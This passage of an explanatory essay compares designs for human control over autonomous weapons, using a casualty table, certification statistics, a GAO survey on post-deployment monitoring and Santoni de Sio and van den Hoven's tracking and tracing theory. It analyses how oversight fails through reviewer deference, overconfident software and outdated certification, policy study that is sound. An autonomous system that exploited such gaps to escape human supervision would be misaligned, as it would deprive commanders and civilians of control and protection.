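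The ICRC has proposed much more definite rules since 2021. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and only within limits on area, duration and scale. Armies would use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. The village drone would be illegal under this proposal even if it never made a mistake, because it targets people. An anti-tank drone in open country could be legal without anyone approving its shots.

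### What each design does when the machine errs less

The proposals and the debate around them contain seven designs for human control. The last two columns of the table compare how many civilians are attacked under each design when the machine wrongly flags 2% of civilians, and after engineers have cut that rate to 0.5%. The figures are for the earlier example of a place with 100 combatants and 900 civilians. The machine detects 95% of the combatants, while the weaker reviewer detects 85% of them and mistakes 8% of civilians for combatants. Her errors are assumed to be independent of the machine's, and she is assumed never to defer to it.

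| Design | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked (2%) | Civilians attacked (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every attack and can overrule the machine | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Person can only veto | 81 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Person orders each attack, machine can halt it | 81 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Machine refers uncertain cases to the person | 94 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Machine acts alone within limits on area and time | 48 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
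| Machine acts alone under a commander's general order | 95 | 18 | 4.5 |

Certification before use has no row, because it settles whether an army may use a weapon in any of these ways.

The main weakness of requiring a person to approve every attack is that it doesn't guarantee civilians any protection. They gain nothing from the machine's greater accuracy if the person may attack people the machine has marked as civilians. A state that adopted this rule would have to add that the person may approve only attacks the machine has recommended, and most short statements of the rule leave that out.

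A veto protects civilians, but fewer of them as the machine improves. With the better machine, the reviewer saves about four civilians instead of 17 and still spares 14 combatants. Her veto is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful killing counts at least 3.4 times as much as a missed combatant. The main weakness of this design is that she would probably save fewer than four in practice, because reviewers tend to defer more to a machine that is rarely wrong.

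Letting the machine halt a human-ordered attack gives the same numbers, since both must agree before anyone dies. But the reviewer has to pick her targets before the software responds, so she can't approve its choices without looking. In this example, she would order 157 attacks and the original machine would halt 75, including 71 aimed at civilians. A person has also chosen everyone who is attacked, which should appeal to those who object to algorithms choosing whom to kill. The White House memorandum wouldn't prohibit this design, as long as the army, not a supplier, controlled the halt.

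Soldiers under fire will want a way to override the software, because it could get them killed if it mistakes the gunman shooting at them for a civilian. An army that lets them override it freely returns to the form of control in the first row of the table. An enemy could also learn what makes the software halt and dress its fighters accordingly. People also have to find the targets without the software's help, which is a lot of work when it could have searched the whole area in seconds.

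Referring only uncertain cases to the reviewer saves most of that work. The table assumes that the original machine flags 113 people, 90 of them with high confidence, and passes the other 23 to the reviewer. Five of the 90 are civilians. She prevents 12 wrongful killings and spares only one or two combatants, with a fifth of the work that a full veto requires. As the machine improves, she should see fewer cases and could spend longer on each.

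The weakness is that she never sees the cases in which the software is wrong with high confidence, so those five civilians in this example have no protection. Software as overconfident as the experimental US Air Force system could leave many more unprotected. If it were wrong with high confidence about all 18 civilians, referral would save none of them.

Limits on targets, area and time reduce the number of civilians the machine can mistake for combatants. In the table, the army confines the machine to an area with half the combatants and a tenth of the civilians. This cuts wrongful attacks from 18 to fewer than two, a bigger reduction than the engineers achieved by improving the software. Limits still help after the software improves, although commanders may then feel safe loosening them. The American directive requires a weapon to stop or request further input from the operator if it can't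 finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend an attack to cover a whole city for a month.

The main weakness of limits is their dependence on a forecast. Refugees may fill a valley that had no civilians in it a few hours earlier, and an army that relies only on limits has nobody watching. The limits also prevent this army from attacking half of its targets.

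Certification is the only one of the seven designs that checks whether the machine makes fewer errors than the reviewer. To be useful here, it would have to compare the machine alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same people. Establishing a lower error rate also requires testing on more people. If the machine makes no mistakes about 150 randomly chosen civilians, testers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 550, roughly the rate required in the earlier example where combatants are rare, the machine would have to make no mistakes about approximately 1,650 civilians.

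A certificate can also go out of date, which is the main weakness of this design. The directive requires a new review if the intended targets or surroundings change substantially, and it requires monitoring after fielding. But in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

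Human command requires the least from the person, who orders a mission and leaves the machine to choose its targets. Civilians get the full benefit of a more accurate machine, and no enemy combatants escape because a reviewer mistakenly vetoed an attack. But almost any weapon meets this standard. An officer is in command whether they order a drone to kill the fighters in one compound this morning or to keep a province quiet until spring. A rule that distinguishes between these orders has to specify how closely the attacks must follow from what the officer wanted and understood.

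### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to specify this is by two philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control what they do if their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines with two conditions:

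- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: its actions must be traceable to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The commander in the earlier example launches the drone to protect a clinic from fighters and wants to kill them only while they are a threat. The drone meets the tracking condition if it attacks an armed man who is advancing on the clinic but holds its fire once he drops his rifle and raises his hands. Software that selected men because they were beside white pickup trucks would fail the condition, even if every man it selected was a fighter.

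The commander can satisfy the tracing condition if he knows that the drone does badly in poor light and has trouble recognising surrender, because he can then fairly be held responsible for launching it at dusk. If he was only given a ten-minute briefing and shown how to launch it, signing the order doesn't satisfy the condition. Someone else, perhaps the officer who certified the drone, would have to satisfy it.

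Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and both may remain unmet if a reviewer approves everything. A reviewer with the final say can even weaken tracking. If she attacks more civilians than the machine would have, the army's attacks follow the commander's reasons less closely. Accurate machines can therefore meet the theory's conditions more easily than the slogan "meaningful human control" suggests, and on this account a well-designed weapon could be under human control with no one watching it.

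The theory's main weakness as a rule for armies is that there is no agreed way to measure either condition. Every weapon responds to some relevant facts and misses others, and the theory sets no limit on how many a weapon may miss. The designer, the commander and the government may also have different reasons. A commander might accept ten civilian deaths to destroy a radar while his government would accept only two, and their drone can't respond to both.

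As machines improve, they can also meet one of the two conditions better and the other worse. A large neural network might tell fighters from farmers better than an older program whose rules every officer had learned. It would track the commander's reasons more closely, but fewer people would understand how it could fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat both conditions as necessary, so the army would have to train someone to understand the new software before using it, even if the older program killed more farmers in the meantime.
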